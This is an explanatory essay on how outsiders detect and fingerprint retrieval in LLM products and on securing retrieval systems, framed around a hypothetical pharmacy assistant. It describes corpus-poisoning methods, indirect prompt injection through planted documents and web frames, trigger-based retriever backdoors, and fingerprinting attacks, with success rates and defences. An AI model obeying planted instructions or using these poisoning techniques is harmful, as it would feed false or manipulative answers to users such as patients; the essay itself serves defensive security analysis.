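That is good evidence that an agent's activity leaks through encryption, but identifying a familiar agent is easier than detecting retrieval in an unfamiliar product. The pharmacy's searches would run between its own servers, where someone monitoring a customer's network couldn't see them. If the assistant also sent each answer all at once instead of word by word, the observer would see little except a delay.

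### Planting a document

A canary document is a planted text containing a unique detail. If that detail appears in an answer, it shows that the system read the document. This test gives false positives very rarely, which is its advantage over the comparison test. An LLM might phrase an answer unusually for many reasons, but it is very unlikely to define a nonsense word exactly as one unknown web page does unless it has read that page.

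The base rates from the earlier example show how much this matters. Suppose that only half of the services that retrieve find the planted page, and that one in 1,000 of the others reproduces its detail by chance. With 30% of services retrieving, a hit is then right

0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.001) ≈ 99.5%

of the time. A miss means much less, because the service may have searched without finding the page.

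Google used the method against Microsoft's search engine, Bing, long before LLM products existed. Its engineers invented about 100 queries that nobody would normally type and gave each an artificial top result, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hiybbprqag*. Fortune's *Google catches Bing in a sting* (2011) reports that one of the queries, "hiybbprqag", led to a seating chart for the Wiltern, a theatre in Los Angeles. The engineers then typed in the queries and clicked on the planted results. Within a couple of weeks, some of these results began to appear in Bing, according to a statement by Google's Amit Singhal quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft and Google squabble over copy claims*.

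Google suspected that Internet Explorer 8 and the Bing Toolbar had passed the engineers' activity to Microsoft, and it regarded the outcome as copying. In Expert Reviews' *Google says Microsoft Bing copies its search results*, Microsoft's Harry Shum replies that Bing learned from the clicks of customers who had agreed to share them, and that these clicks were a small part of more than 1,000 signals. Both accounts fit the planted results, which showed that information had travelled from Google's results to Bing but not whether to call this copying a rival or learning from users.

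In July 2025 Abhishek Iyer, a former Google search engineer, used the same approach on ChatGPT. In a post that Schwartz (2025) reproduces, he describes making up a word, putting it on a page that no other page linked to, and submitting the page only to Google. ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, could then define the word. PPC Land reports that the free version could not, and that some links in ChatGPT's answers contained "srsltid", a tracking label that Google adds.

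ChatGPT was already known to search the web, so Iyer tested where its results came from rather than whether it used retrieval. If a provider disclosed neither, the same method would reveal both that the product used retrieval and where the results came from.

*ChatGPT Is Using Google Search*, by McKenzie, describes a second test, run in August, that used a page about an invented marketing term, "NexorbalOptimization". The site's crawling rules permitted only Google's crawler to visit the page. ChatGPT Plus quoted the page word for word when Google had indexed it but Bing and DuckDuckGo had not. Perplexity also found the page, but Claude 4 Sonnet and the free version of ChatGPT did not.

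Such tests are not definitive, although PPC Land calls them that because only Google's index contained the words. McKenzie's site excluded other crawlers with robots.txt, a file that lists pages crawlers should not visit but can't block access to them. A crawler that ignored the file could have read the page without Google. This is a real possibility for Perplexity. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) quotes an accusation by the internet company Cloudflare that Perplexity used undeclared crawlers and ignored robots.txt files, though Perplexity has said that it respects them. Perplexity's success with McKenzie's page therefore doesn't show that it was using Google.

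In *Confirmed*, the SEO consultant Aleyda Solis used a better way to separate the possible sources. Solis published a real page listing four tools and asked ChatGPT about it repeatedly. ChatGPT failed to find the page at first, and again after Google had indexed it but not yet shown it in public results. Once the page appeared there, ChatGPT answered but named only one of the four tools, which matched the snippet, the short preview that Google shows under a link. Bing had not indexed the page.

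When Bing later added the page with a different snippet, ChatGPT's answer still matched one of Google's snippets. That match is stronger evidence about the source than a nonsense word, since a crawler that had read the page itself would have had all four tools. Solis also noticed that Google's chatbot, Gemini, could read the page before any search engine had indexed it, because it fetched the page directly from the address in the question. A canary can reveal retrieval even when no search index is involved.

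None of these tests could show whether OpenAI got Google's results from Google or from a reseller such as SerpApi. They also could not show how often ChatGPT relied on those results, because each tester chose a page that other search engines were unlikely to have.

### Reddit's test post

Reddit used a canary as evidence in its lawsuit against Perplexity, SerpApi and two other scraping companies. Its complaint describes a test post that only Google's search engine could crawl and that was "not otherwise accessible anywhere on the internet". Within hours, the post's contents appeared in Perplexity's answers.

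The speed matters because an LLM may learn a planted page in training if the page stays online for months, then repeat it later without any search. A delay of a few hours practically rules that out. If Reddit did block every other route, its test also avoids the weakness of robots.txt.

Reddit argues that the only possible explanation is that Perplexity, its co-defendants or both scraped the post from Google's results. It alleges that Perplexity worked with "one or more" of the three scraping companies. Even if Reddit's explanation is correct, the test post can't show who did the scraping or which of those companies Perplexity worked with.

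Perplexity pointed to this gap in January 2026, when it asked the court to dismiss the case. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) reports that Perplexity argued that buying scraped data does not violate the law Reddit relies on, and that a "remarkable" number of steps separated the company from the alleged wrongdoing.

Whitford (2026) reported on July 31, in *Reddit’s US claims against Perplexity AI, scraper survive under DMCA reading*, that Judge Paul Engelmayer had let most of Reddit's claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act go ahead against Perplexity and SerpApi. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), he found it plausible that Perplexity itself had got around Google's barrier, because Reddit alleged that the company set the terms of the searches and ran the queries. A ruling at this stage assumes that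 the allegations are true, so it doesn't establish that the test post proves what Reddit says it does.

Company records may eventually reveal the missing steps, but perhaps not all. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that follows AI lawsuits, reports that Reddit has been unable to find one of the scraping companies, AWMProxy, and that the case will proceed without it.

A canary is much harder to plant in a closed knowledge base than on the web, where anyone can publish a page for a web-searching product to find. A customer can't add a document to the pharmacy's collection, but the publisher of its drug compendium could put a harmless invented detail, such as a fictitious reference number, in the licensed copy and ask the assistant about it. An outsider without that access has to use the statistical tests or the separate methods for checking whether a known document is in a private collection.

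## What an attacker gains by detecting retrieval

An attacker who detects retrieval learns that a product's answers depend on text that someone can change, and that its prompts may contain private text. An outsider may only have to change a leaflet to change what the pharmacy assistant says about ibuprofen, whereas changing what an LLM learned in training would require interfering with the training itself. And because the software adds five chunks to each prompt, some prompts will contain staff guidance that the chain never meant customers to read.

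Jiang and colleagues describe their detection method as a reconnaissance tool. Once an attacker identifies the services that use retrieval, they can try to guess the knowledge base and choose an attack to suit it. Guessing the knowledge base is much less reliable than detecting retrieval. With three candidates, the researchers named the right knowledge base at most 66.91% of the time, compared with 33.33% by chance.

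An attacker may be able to get the private text just by asking questions, but changing the answers also requires a way to add text to the knowledge base.

### Planted documents

*Mirage*, a 2025 paper on corpus poisoning that is unrelated to the timing study of the same name, sets out two conditions for changing a product's answers with a planted document. The retriever has to pick the document for relevant questions, and the document then has to steer the LLM towards the attacker's answer. The chance of success is therefore

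P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(answer changes, given retrieved)

If someone planted a leaflet in the pharmacy's collection that the retriever returned 70% of the time, and the LLM based its answer on it in 60% of those cases, the attack would succeed 42% of the time.

A planted document can do harm even if the LLM's answer doesn't repeat its claims. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) points out that such a document can displace genuine evidence from the top-k results. The pharmacy's prompt holds five chunks, so five planted ones could displace every real warning about ibuprofen.

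*RIPRAG* (Lv, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who knows that a product uses retrieval to answer questions and has a database, but doesn't know what the product's components are or how they fit together. The attacker can add documents to the database and ask the product questions. In one of the paper's examples, the attacker tries to make the product say that the shopping site Taobao belongs to ByteDance.

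The attacker trains a small language model to write the planted documents by trial and error. In each round, the model writes some documents, the attacker adds them to the database, and the attacker asks the target question. The model's reward is

R = λs + (1 − λ)t

Here s is 1 if the product gives the attacker's answer and 0 if it doesn't. The second term, t, is higher when the document's wording matches the question and contains the desired answer, and λ sets the balance between the two. The model needs t because almost every early attempt fails, and it can't learn from a constant score of zero. Removing t cut the success rate on MS MARCO from 78% to 6%.

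In the hardest version of the test, the attacker could plant only one document per question, and the product combined two embedding models with a reranker. The attack still succeeded on 87 to 100% of questions when the LLM was GLM4-9B, a small open-weight model. With the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, it succeeded on 49 to 55%, compared with 15 to 39% for an earlier method that copies the question into the planted document.

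Lv and colleagues also tested defences. Rewriting the question before the search lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 94% to 76% with GLM4-9B. RobustRAG, which filters out claims that too few retrieved documents support, worked much better. With its threshold set at three documents, a single planted document could never succeed, so the researchers allowed the attacker three. The attack then succeeded 14% to 36% of the time.

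RIPRAG has two serious limitations. It typically needs hundreds to thousands of rounds of adding documents and asking questions, which a provider might notice. It also needs permission to add documents, which a well-secured system may not give.

Other attacks require the attacker to do less but know more. In *The Silent Saboteur*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with an ordinary document that ranked too low to be retrieved. They replaced words with synonyms until the altered copy entered the top-k and changed the answer. With one such copy in a collection of more than 8.8 million documents, the attack succeeded nearly 50% of the time.

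The attacker in Song and colleagues' study needs to see which documents the product retrieved in order to train an imitation of its retriever. Hiding the sources makes this harder. But the researchers got a list of those documents by prompting the product for it, so leaving citations out of the interface may not be enough.

### Instructions hidden in documents

A planted document can contain instructions as well as false information. Since the retrieved chunks are in the same prompt as the provider's instructions, the LLM may follow an instruction in a chunk as if the provider had written it. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. For example, a planted leaflet in the pharmacy's collection might include an instruction to recommend a particular brand whenever a customer mentions pain.

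During training, RIPRAG's document-writing model learned this technique by itself. One document, written for a question about whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first, began by explaining that the text should lead to the answer "Penelope Lively". It then gave the correct birth years, 1859 and 1933, but concluded that 1933 was earlier. A person checking new documents would probably have rejected it.

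Instructions can be harder to find on a web page. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) describes a test using the real website of a hospital system, MUSC Health. A third-party frame on the page contained an instruction for AI assistants to click on something before continuing with the user's task. The page's address was trustworthy, but the hospital hadn't written all the text an agent would read there.

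A user who follows a citation to check an answer may find nothing wrong, because the attacker's text may not be visible on the page. One attack in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) changes the text that software extracts from a page but leaves the visible page harmless. Another changes only the search snippet.

*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, describes a third mechanism, the backdoor, which takes effect only when a particular trigger is present. In one version, the attacker supplies a compromised retriever that returns the planted documents for questions containing the trigger. Test questions without the trigger wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

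A planted instruction also appears in the same prompt as the other chunks the retriever picked. If those four chunks contain private staff guidance, an attacker could use the instruction to ask the LLM to repeat them. An attacker who detects retrieval may therefore be able to both insert text into the prompt and extract private text from it.

### The security case for concealment

The argument that hiding retrieval makes a product safer depends on four premises:

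1. Attackers need to know that the product uses retrieval.
2. They don't already know.
3. They can't find out cheaply.
4. Hiding it costs the provider little.

The first premise is true of many published attacks. *ShieldRAG* (2026), which proposes a defence, assumes an attacker who can access the knowledge base and understands how the product's retrieval and generation work.

*The RAG Paradox* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for concealing sources. The paradox is that citing sources earns users' trust but also shows attackers where to plant text. The researchers published a LinkedIn profile and a Wikipedia entry about a person they had invented, and ChatGPT and Perplexity used the false information in their answers.

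Choi and colleagues also tested a broader attack offline, in which the attacker fills the disclosed sources with false documents without targeting any particular question. The damage was usually modest. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell by nearly 21% with one retriever but by only about 2 to 4% with the others. Still, the attacker starts from the list of sources, so hiding the list would make the attack harder.

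This is a better argument for hiding the sources than for hiding retrieval itself. Even if the sources are hidden, an attacker can guess obvious ones such as Wikipedia and Reddit. A planted page will also reach any product whose search returns it, even if the attacker has never heard of that product.

The difficult part is getting a search to return the page, because the attacker doesn't know what users will ask and the agent rewrites the queries. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) calls this a retrieval barrier, and two recent studies found ways around it.

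In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) chose subjects on which the web had little reliable information. In their example, a fraudster mentions an invented supplement called "Ulvexa" in a forum for parents, and a parent then asks a chatbot whether it is safe. Almost no other pages mention Ulvexa, so the chatbot's search is likely to find the fraudster's page.

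The researchers created 56 such gaps, published one page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. Their answers included the page's content or a link to it in 31% of cases, or 42.3% excluding new sites that search engines had to discover unaided. Asking sceptically made little difference. The products attached a warning to only 26.8% of the planted content they used or cited. The main limitation is that each question already contained the attacker's terms, so the result doesn't apply to a parent who asks about supplements in general.

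Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, added text to pages that were already popular. They studied deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. To find good targets, they calculated how often a page u came up across a group of related questions:

ρ(u) = questions for which the agent retrieved u / all questions in the group

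One agent, OmniThink, retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product-comparison group, so ρ was 1. An attacker who can comment on a page like that doesn't have to predict what anyone will ask.

In one test, the researchers added 12 words praising a fictitious restaurant to the search snippet of a Reddit thread about food in Austin, Texas. The agent recommended the restaurant and cited the thread. Across all tests, changing one page by as few as 13 words could be enough for agents to retrieve the planted text in 57 to 76% of runs and cite it in 38 to 51% of reports. The researchers altered the search results sent to the agents and did not change any live web pages.

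Zhang and colleagues say that an attacker needs only an ordinary search engine to find suitable pages, but in their experiments they chose the pages by watching the agents' searches, which outsiders often can't do. They also couldn't run the full attack on commercial products, but they found that 12.1% of the citations in Gemini's research reports led to user-generated content, so the opportunity exists there too.

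At least when a product searches the open web, attackers can sometimes publish a page and wait for the product to retrieve it, without knowing what the product conceals about its retrieval. Concealment may better protect a closed knowledge base, where attackers can't plant a page this way.

### Who can add documents?

A better defence for a closed knowledge base is to control who may add documents. If only three pharmacists can add to the staff guidance, a customer can't poison it even if they know exactly how the system works. This protection works equally well whether or not retrieval is secret. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier research for assuming that attackers can add documents, which they consider often unrealistic for proprietary or curated collections.

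A defender of concealment could reply that such controls fail. *DenialRAG* (2026) tests an attacker who can plant only one document, perhaps by editing a public paragraph or changing an entry in an internal knowledge base. The planted text names the correct answer, rejects it and gives a reason to prefer the attacker's. A careless employee or a stolen password could be enough to let an attacker plant it.

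That is a good reason not to rely on access controls alone, but secrecy adds little protection against the same attacker. A pharmacist who can edit the guidance almost certainly knows that the assistant uses it, and so would someone who had broken into the pharmacist's account and looked around.

Secrecy would be more useful if outsiders were adding documents without knowing it. Suppose the pharmacy's software copied customer reviews into the knowledge base. Any customer could then poison it, but few would think to try if they didn't know where their reviews went. The pharmacy would still be safer if it kept the reviews out or checked them first.

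### Do attackers already know, and can they find out?

The second premise, that attackers don't already know a product uses retrieval, is false for products that advertise retrieval or show citations. Guerra and colleagues found that ChatGPT's interface even exposed detailed internal search queries, and they reported this to OpenAI because an attacker could use those queries. If a product's use of retrieval is undisclosed, the premise may hold for strangers, but not for staff, former staff or the companies that host the product.

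The third premise, that detecting retrieval takes a lot of effort, looks weak. Jiang and colleagues' test worked fairly well with only ten questions, while RIPRAG needs hundreds or thousands of rounds.

A provider could limit the number of questions per customer or watch for suspicious patterns. These measures would hinder RIPRAG much more than detection, since ten trivia questions look like ordinary use. They would also work even if the provider didn't hide its use of retrieval.

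The fourth premise is that concealing sources takes almost no effort. This is true of removing citations, but doing so deprives users of a warning. Someone who sees that a restaurant recommendation came from one Reddit comment can discount it. Guerra and colleagues make a similar point about search engines, whose results pages show when only blogs and fringe forums cover a subject. A chatbot's fluent answer can hide this.

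Hiding sources also prevents outsiders from spotting a poisoned source and reporting it. The provider can partly make up for this by keeping a private record of the sources behind each answer, so that its staff can investigate complaints. But those complaints would depend on users noticing that an answer was wrong without seeing a source that might make them suspicious.

### How much secrecy adds to the cost of an attack

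A simple model shows how much protection secrecy could give. Suppose that a share p of services use retrieval, and that an attack costs c and works only on those services. An attacker who can't tell them apart has to attack 1/p services on average to find one that retrieves. The cost per useful target is then

blind attack: c/p

Now suppose that a perfect test for retrieval costs d. The attacker still has to test 1/p services on average, but attacks only the one that retrieves:

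test first: d/p + c

Testing first is cheaper when d/p + c is less than c/p, which simplifies to

d < c(1 − p)

An attacker who knew from the start which services used retrieval would spend only c per useful target. Secrecy multiplies that cost by at most 1/p, because the attacker can always skip the test and attack blindly. The limit is 3.3 when p = 0.3 and 1.1 when p = 0.9.

The real effect is usually smaller, because a test takes so few questions. In a hypothetical case, a test takes ten questions and an attack like RIPRAG takes 1,000.

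| Attacker's approach | Cost per useful target, p = 0.3 | Cost per useful target, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Already knows which services retrieve | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attacks blindly | 3,333 | 1,111 |
| Uses a perfect test first | 1,033 | 1,011 |
| Uses a test that errs 20% of the time in each direction | 1,625 | 1,042 |

With p = 0.3, testing is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 700 questions. If the test is perfect, secrecy increases the number of questions an attacker needs by about 3%. With the imperfect test, the increase is about 63%, because some of the services it flags don't use retrieval and the attacker wastes questions on them. Even that increase probably wouldn't deter someone prepared to ask 1,000 questions.

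The value of p has probably risen. Jiang and colleagues, citing sources from 2023 and 2024, estimate that more than 30% of commercial uses of LLMs involved retrieval. Tang and colleagues now describe it as the default way to add knowledge. As retrieval becomes more common, attackers can simply assume that a product uses it.

The model leaves out the chance that an attack fails against a service that uses retrieval. If such attacks succeed a fraction r of the time, the attacker spends 1/r times as much per success with either approach, so the condition for testing first stays the same.

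More importantly, the model omits the fact that one planted web page can reach many products at once. The attacker spends the effort c only once and doesn't have to choose between services, so hiding which of them retrieve doesn't increase the effort required. The model also doesn't suit an employee attacking a closed knowledge base, who already knows that it exists. It best describes an attacker who must spend effort on each service separately and doesn't know whether the text they submit will reach a knowledge base, as with the pharmacy's customer reviews.

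Concealment gains some value if failed attacks are risky for the attacker. With p = 0.3, a blind attacker wastes an average of 2.3 attacks for each useful target, and any of these might alert a provider. But a test that takes little effort also removes most of that risk.

### Security through obscurity

Hiding retrieval to prevent attacks is a form of security through obscurity, which relies on attackers not knowing how a system is built. Security experts have distrusted this approach since long before computers existed.

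In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military codes. The second was that a system must not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated this as "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas (2023) explains in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* that in the modern version, a code's security should come only from its keys, and its designers should treat everything else as public.

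Petitcolas draws a more general lesson from Kerckhoffs, that any secret may leak, so a secure system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace. If the pharmacy chain's password for editing documents leaks, the chain can change it in a minute. But if customers discover that the assistant uses retrieval, the chain can't replace that secret without rebuilding the product.

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), applied the same idea to computers as the principle of open design. They argued, on a page reproduced in Levchenko's course slides *Principles* (2017), that protection should depend on possession of keys or passwords and not on attackers' ignorance. Reviewers can then examine the design without weakening it, and sceptical users can check that it is good enough for them. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep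 a widely distributed system secret.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" acknowledges in a footnote that not everyone agreed that a system's design should be public, especially people used to military security. Those critics accepted that a system shouldn't depend on secrecy, but they still wanted to keep the design secret because this could make an attack harder and more likely to be noticed. That is the most defensible reason for hiding retrieval, though how much it helps depends on how easily an attacker can learn the secret.

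The legal scholar Peter Swire tried to work out when secrecy helps, a question he described on the Full Disclosure mailing list as how far Kerckhoffs's assumption applies outside cryptography. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who sees the cover collapse will walk around it and can tell their friends where it is. The value of hiding a defence therefore depends on whether attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt, and share what they learn.

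All three conditions make the use of retrieval harder to hide. Anyone can easily question a public assistant many times. Its answers contain evidence of retrieval, as the detection experiments showed. Once one person publishes a convincing test, nobody else needs to repeat it.

Swire suggests that defenders can recover some of the advantage by changing their defences unpredictably. A provider could change its monitoring rules or passwords this way, but changing the retriever wouldn't hide retrieval, since switching retrievers hardly affected Jiang and colleagues' results.

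Swire also allows that obscurity can help a little against unskilled attackers. Many of them follow a script and give up when one step fails, and his interviews with security experts suggested that knowledge of a new attack often spreads surprisingly slowly. Such an attacker might not think to test the pharmacy assistant for retrieval until someone adds that test to the script.

Swire makes a stronger exception for surveillance. A hidden camera, unlike a pit, doesn't reveal itself when it works, so burglars can return many times without learning where it is. The pharmacy could similarly keep its method of checking new documents for planted text secret. An attacker whose document disappeared would know that something had caught it, but not necessarily what.

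Swire's 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, weighs how much disclosure helps attackers against how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) notes that the model ranks its factors as high or low rather than numerically, so deciding which case a secret fits takes some judgement.

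| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

A public product's use of retrieval probably belongs under "open source", since attackers can easily discover it and knowing about it helps users judge answers. A list of publicly editable sources fits "information sharing", because it helps users check answers but also shows attackers where to plant text. The details of the pharmacy's checks on new documents fit the military case. Publishing them would help someone write a leaflet that passed the checks, and would do little for a customer asking about ibuprofen.

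## Can the models, retriever and instructions be hidden?

A provider that can't hide its use of retrieval may still want to hide details such as the embedding model that searches the documents, the LLM that writes the answers and the system prompt. A rival pharmacy chain could use this information to build a similar assistant, and an attacker who knows the retriever can tailor poisoned documents to it.

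Researchers have identified both retrievers and LLMs by fingerprinting, which means working out which hidden component a system uses from its observable behaviour. Retrievers might seem harder to identify, because customers of an answer-only product never see what the retriever returned.

### Why embedding models disagree

Developers train embedding models on overlapping data and for similar purposes, and some researchers argue that the models' embeddings have much the same geometry. Most retrievers return similar results for easy questions. If only one chunk in the pharmacy's collection mentions a particular antifungal cream, almost any retriever will rank that chunk first when a customer asks about the cream.

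Retrievers' results differ more when many chunks match a question almost equally well. A question about ibuprofen and stomach pain might match 40 chunks with nearly the same similarity, so small differences between two embedding models would change which five are included in the prompt.

Garra and colleagues used these disagreements in a fingerprinting method called TellTail, published in October 2026. If the product shows its retrieved passages, the attacker asks 20 ordinary questions and pools the passages into a small stand-in collection. The attacker runs the same questions through each candidate retriever and accepts a candidate only if its top-k passages match the product's on every question. If no candidate matches, the attacker concludes the product's retriever isn't among the candidates. If several match, the attacker makes no guess.

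Questions about a single subject worked much better than questions on mixed subjects when the passages came in no particular order. With five passages visible, 20 questions about Harry Potter gave the right result about 95% of the time. Twenty questions on unrelated subjects gave the right result at most 58% of the time, even with 50 passages visible.

### Identifying a retriever from answers alone

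An attacker who sees only answers has no passages to compare, so Garra and colleagues prepared a separate set of questions for each candidate retriever. Each question combines ordinary text, for example about George Washington, with 30 tokens of apparent nonsense. An optimisation program chooses these tokens so that one particular retriever places the whole question close to an unrelated topic, such as Harry Potter.

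Write q for the ordinary part, s for the nonsense, R for the candidate retriever and z for the average embedding of several passages about Harry Potter. The program looks for the s that maximises

sim(R(q followed by s), z)

If the product uses R, its search should return passages about Harry Potter. The question also asks what the retrieved text is about, so the answer will reveal the topic. The nonsense text should have little effect on other retrievers. In a collection of 8.8 million passages, the intended retriever returned an average of 90.4 passages about Harry Potter in its top 100, compared with 3.8 for other retrievers.

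The method fails if the nonsense contains obvious clues, because a word like "wizard" would lead any retriever to the target. Garra and colleagues therefore banned the half of the vocabulary closest in meaning to the target. In a test aimed at single passages, the wrong retriever ranked the target in its top three 56.2% of the time without the ban and 3.0% with it. The right retriever still did so 91.4% of the time with the ban, down from 99.4%.

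The researchers tested 53 retrievers with a list of 19 candidates.

| What the attacker sees | Questions asked | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| Passages in order | 20 | 53 of 53 (100%) |
| Three passages in no order | 400 | 50 of 53 (94.3%) |
| Answers only, simple test system | 190 | 49 of 53 (92.5%) |
| Answers only, full OpenWebUI deployment | 190 | 44 of 53 (83.0%) |

The attacker asked either 190 questions, ten for each of the 19 candidates, or 400 questions, 20 for each candidate plus 20 to collect passages. When the passages were ordered, the attacker needed to see only the top two, and a single question was enough if the top ten were visible.

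Hiding the passages therefore made little difference to the attacker's success. With no passages visible, the attacker identified one fewer of the 53 retrievers than with three unordered passages. Hiding them made the attack more conspicuous, however, because the attacker had to send strings of nonsense instead of 20 normal questions. A provider that watches for strange input might notice, although Garra and colleagues expect that attackers could make the questions look more natural. With only 38 of the 190 questions, two for each candidate, the attacker still got the right result more than 80% of the time.

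The attacker also needs to know one topic in the collection, which is easy when the target is a pharmacy. Garra and colleagues repeated the answer-only test on about 2,400 medical passages, with kidney disease as the target, and again scored 92.5%.

### What the score counts as a success

The attacker's list contained only 19 of the 53 retrievers. For the other 34, the correct result was "unknown", so an attacker who always answered "unknown" would score 34/53, or 64%, without asking any questions. Asking questions on unrelated subjects scored lower, at 58%.

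The OpenWebUI result is more reliable. The researchers identified 16 of the 19 listed retrievers (84%) and correctly rejected 28 of the 34 unlisted ones (82%), so the easy "unknown" answers didn't inflate the score. But they wrongly matched the other six to listed retrievers, so 16 of their 22 matches (73%) were correct.

That last figure depends on how many products use a retriever from the list. If 90% do, a positive identification is right

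0.9 × 0.84 / (0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.18) ≈ 98%

of the time. If only 20% do, it is right about 54% of the time. The list included many popular open models, so the higher figure may be closer for small products built from standard parts. It had only one model with closed weights, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

The method repeatedly mistook nomic-v1 for nomic-v1.5, a closely related release. An attacker who made this mistake might still be able to write poisoned documents that worked.

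### Query rewriting and reranking

OpenWebUI is open-source software for running a chatbot that can search the user's own documents. Garra and colleagues installed it with its default settings, including query rewriting, and added a reranker that chose three chunks from the retriever's top 100. The knowledge base contained the first Harry Potter novel and some computer science textbooks.

Query rewriting was the bigger obstacle. Before each question, the researchers sent a message asking the software to search for the next message exactly as written. This doubled the number of messages to 380 and worked only partly. When the product used the intended retriever, the top three results all came from Harry Potter for 96% of the questions without rewriting and 84% with it.

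Most of the decline came from a few retrievers. Successful questions fell from ten out of ten to three for the smaller of two Qwen models, and from nine to one for nomic-modernbert. These were two of the three listed retrievers that the researchers missed.

A stricter rewriting step might defeat the method. When the researchers removed half of the nonsense, only 35% of the questions still worked, and with a quarter of it left, 2% did. OpenWebUI's rewriter reads the recent conversation, which is why the advance message helped. A provider could give the rewriter only the latest question, but the rewriter would then handle follow-up questions such as "and for children?" badly.

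Reranking made almost no difference. Even with query rewriting on, the intended retriever returned 100 chunks about Harry Potter and nothing else for 71% of the questions, so any reranker would have had nothing else to choose from. The researchers also compared 6,395 pairs of runs that searched for identical text, one with the reranker and one without. Adding the reranker never changed whether all three final chunks were about Harry Potter.

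However, a knowledge base with only two subjects is artificial. Garra and colleagues suspect that it caused some of the false identifications, because nonsense that pushed a search away from computer science had to push it towards Harry Potter. They also tested only systems that search mainly by embeddings. Many products add keyword search, and it isn't clear how well the method would work on those.

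### Eliminating candidates one by one

A simpler method needs visible passages but no optimised nonsense. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, published in July, compared the set of passages that a product returned, A, with the set that a candidate retriever returned for the same question, B. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

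If two sets of three passages have two passages in common, they contain four different passages in total, so J is 2/4, or 0.5. The attacker eliminates a candidate as soon as J falls below 1 and continues until one candidate is left.

With 13 open models and three visible passages, 1,249 of 7,433 computer-generated questions (17%) were each enough to identify the right model. With five visible passages, 4,547 (61%) were. An attacker who picked questions at random usually needed only a few.

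Typing random characters also worked. In tests on AnythingLLM, another program for chatting with documents, the LLM generally refused to answer, but the software still retrieved and displayed passages.

This method requires more of the attacker than TellTail does. Raelijohn and colleagues assume that the documents are public, so that the attacker can search the same collection, and that the right retriever is on the list of candidates. If it isn't, the attacker may eliminate every candidate or be left with a wrong one. The pharmacy's public leaflets would meet the first condition, but its staff guidance wouldn't.

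The results with a reranker are also hard to interpret. Raelijohn and colleagues found that even more questions separated the models when the product used a reranker and the candidates didn't. But a reranker can change the results of the right model too, and the attacker would then eliminate it along with the others.

As a defence, the researchers tried discarding passages below a minimum similarity. A minimum of 0.6 reduced the number of useful questions from 1,249 to 194, and 0.75 reduced it to eight. The effect on retrieval quality depended on the retriever. At 0.75, the share of relevant passages that all-MiniLM-L6-v2 found in its top 1,000 fell from 97% to 39%. With e5-large-v2 the share didn't fall, but only because nearly every passage scored above 0.75, so that minimum probably gives e5-large-v2 little protection.

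Raelijohn and colleagues also suggest hiding the passages, although they didn't test this. It would stop their own method, but TellTail's results show that other methods would still work.

Changing the retriever wouldn't restore secrecy for long. The provider would have to embed every chunk again, because embeddings from different models aren't comparable, while the attacker could reuse the same 190 questions. A retriever that isn't on any public list would be harder to identify, since TellTail usually returns "unknown" for these. But a retriever adapted from a public model might resemble the original closely enough to be identified.

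### Guessing the knowledge base and the LLM

Jiang and colleagues tried to extend RAG-ID, their method for detecting retrieval, to identify a product's knowledge base and LLM.

To identify the knowledge base, the attacker asks questions from several candidate collections and measures how similar each answer is to its question. An answer based on the right collection usually repeats the question's subject, while "I don't know" doesn't. With three candidates and 20 questions, the researchers report an average accuracy of 66.91% over six LLMs. With five questions, the average was slightly higher, at 68.66%, and accuracy reached 74.82% for GPT-4o.

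Asking more questions therefore didn't help, which suggests the errors are systematic. The three collections also came from different public question sets. Two licensed drug compendiums would probably be much harder to tell apart, since both would answer most questions about ibuprofen.

To identify the LLM, the attacker waits until the product can't answer a question, then looks for an LLM that gives a similar response without retrieval. With 20 questions, this method was right 36.04% of the time, compared with 16.67% by chance. The result was probably poor partly because the test system instructs its LLM to admit ignorance, which many LLMs would do in much the same words.

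Methods designed for LLMs do much better. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) identified which of 42 LLMs an application was using, with 95.3% accuracy after eight questions and about 90% after three. A good question gets different answers from different LLMs, but similar answers from the same LLM under different system prompts and settings. The researchers trained a classifier on answers collected under many such settings, some of which included retrieved text.

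Asking an LLM for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. Pasquini and colleagues found that OpenChat 3.5 gave its name as ChatGPT, and that Qwen2-7B, made by Alibaba, named DeepMind. Questions about training data or the date of the last update were more useful, because even a false answer tends to be characteristic of a particular model.

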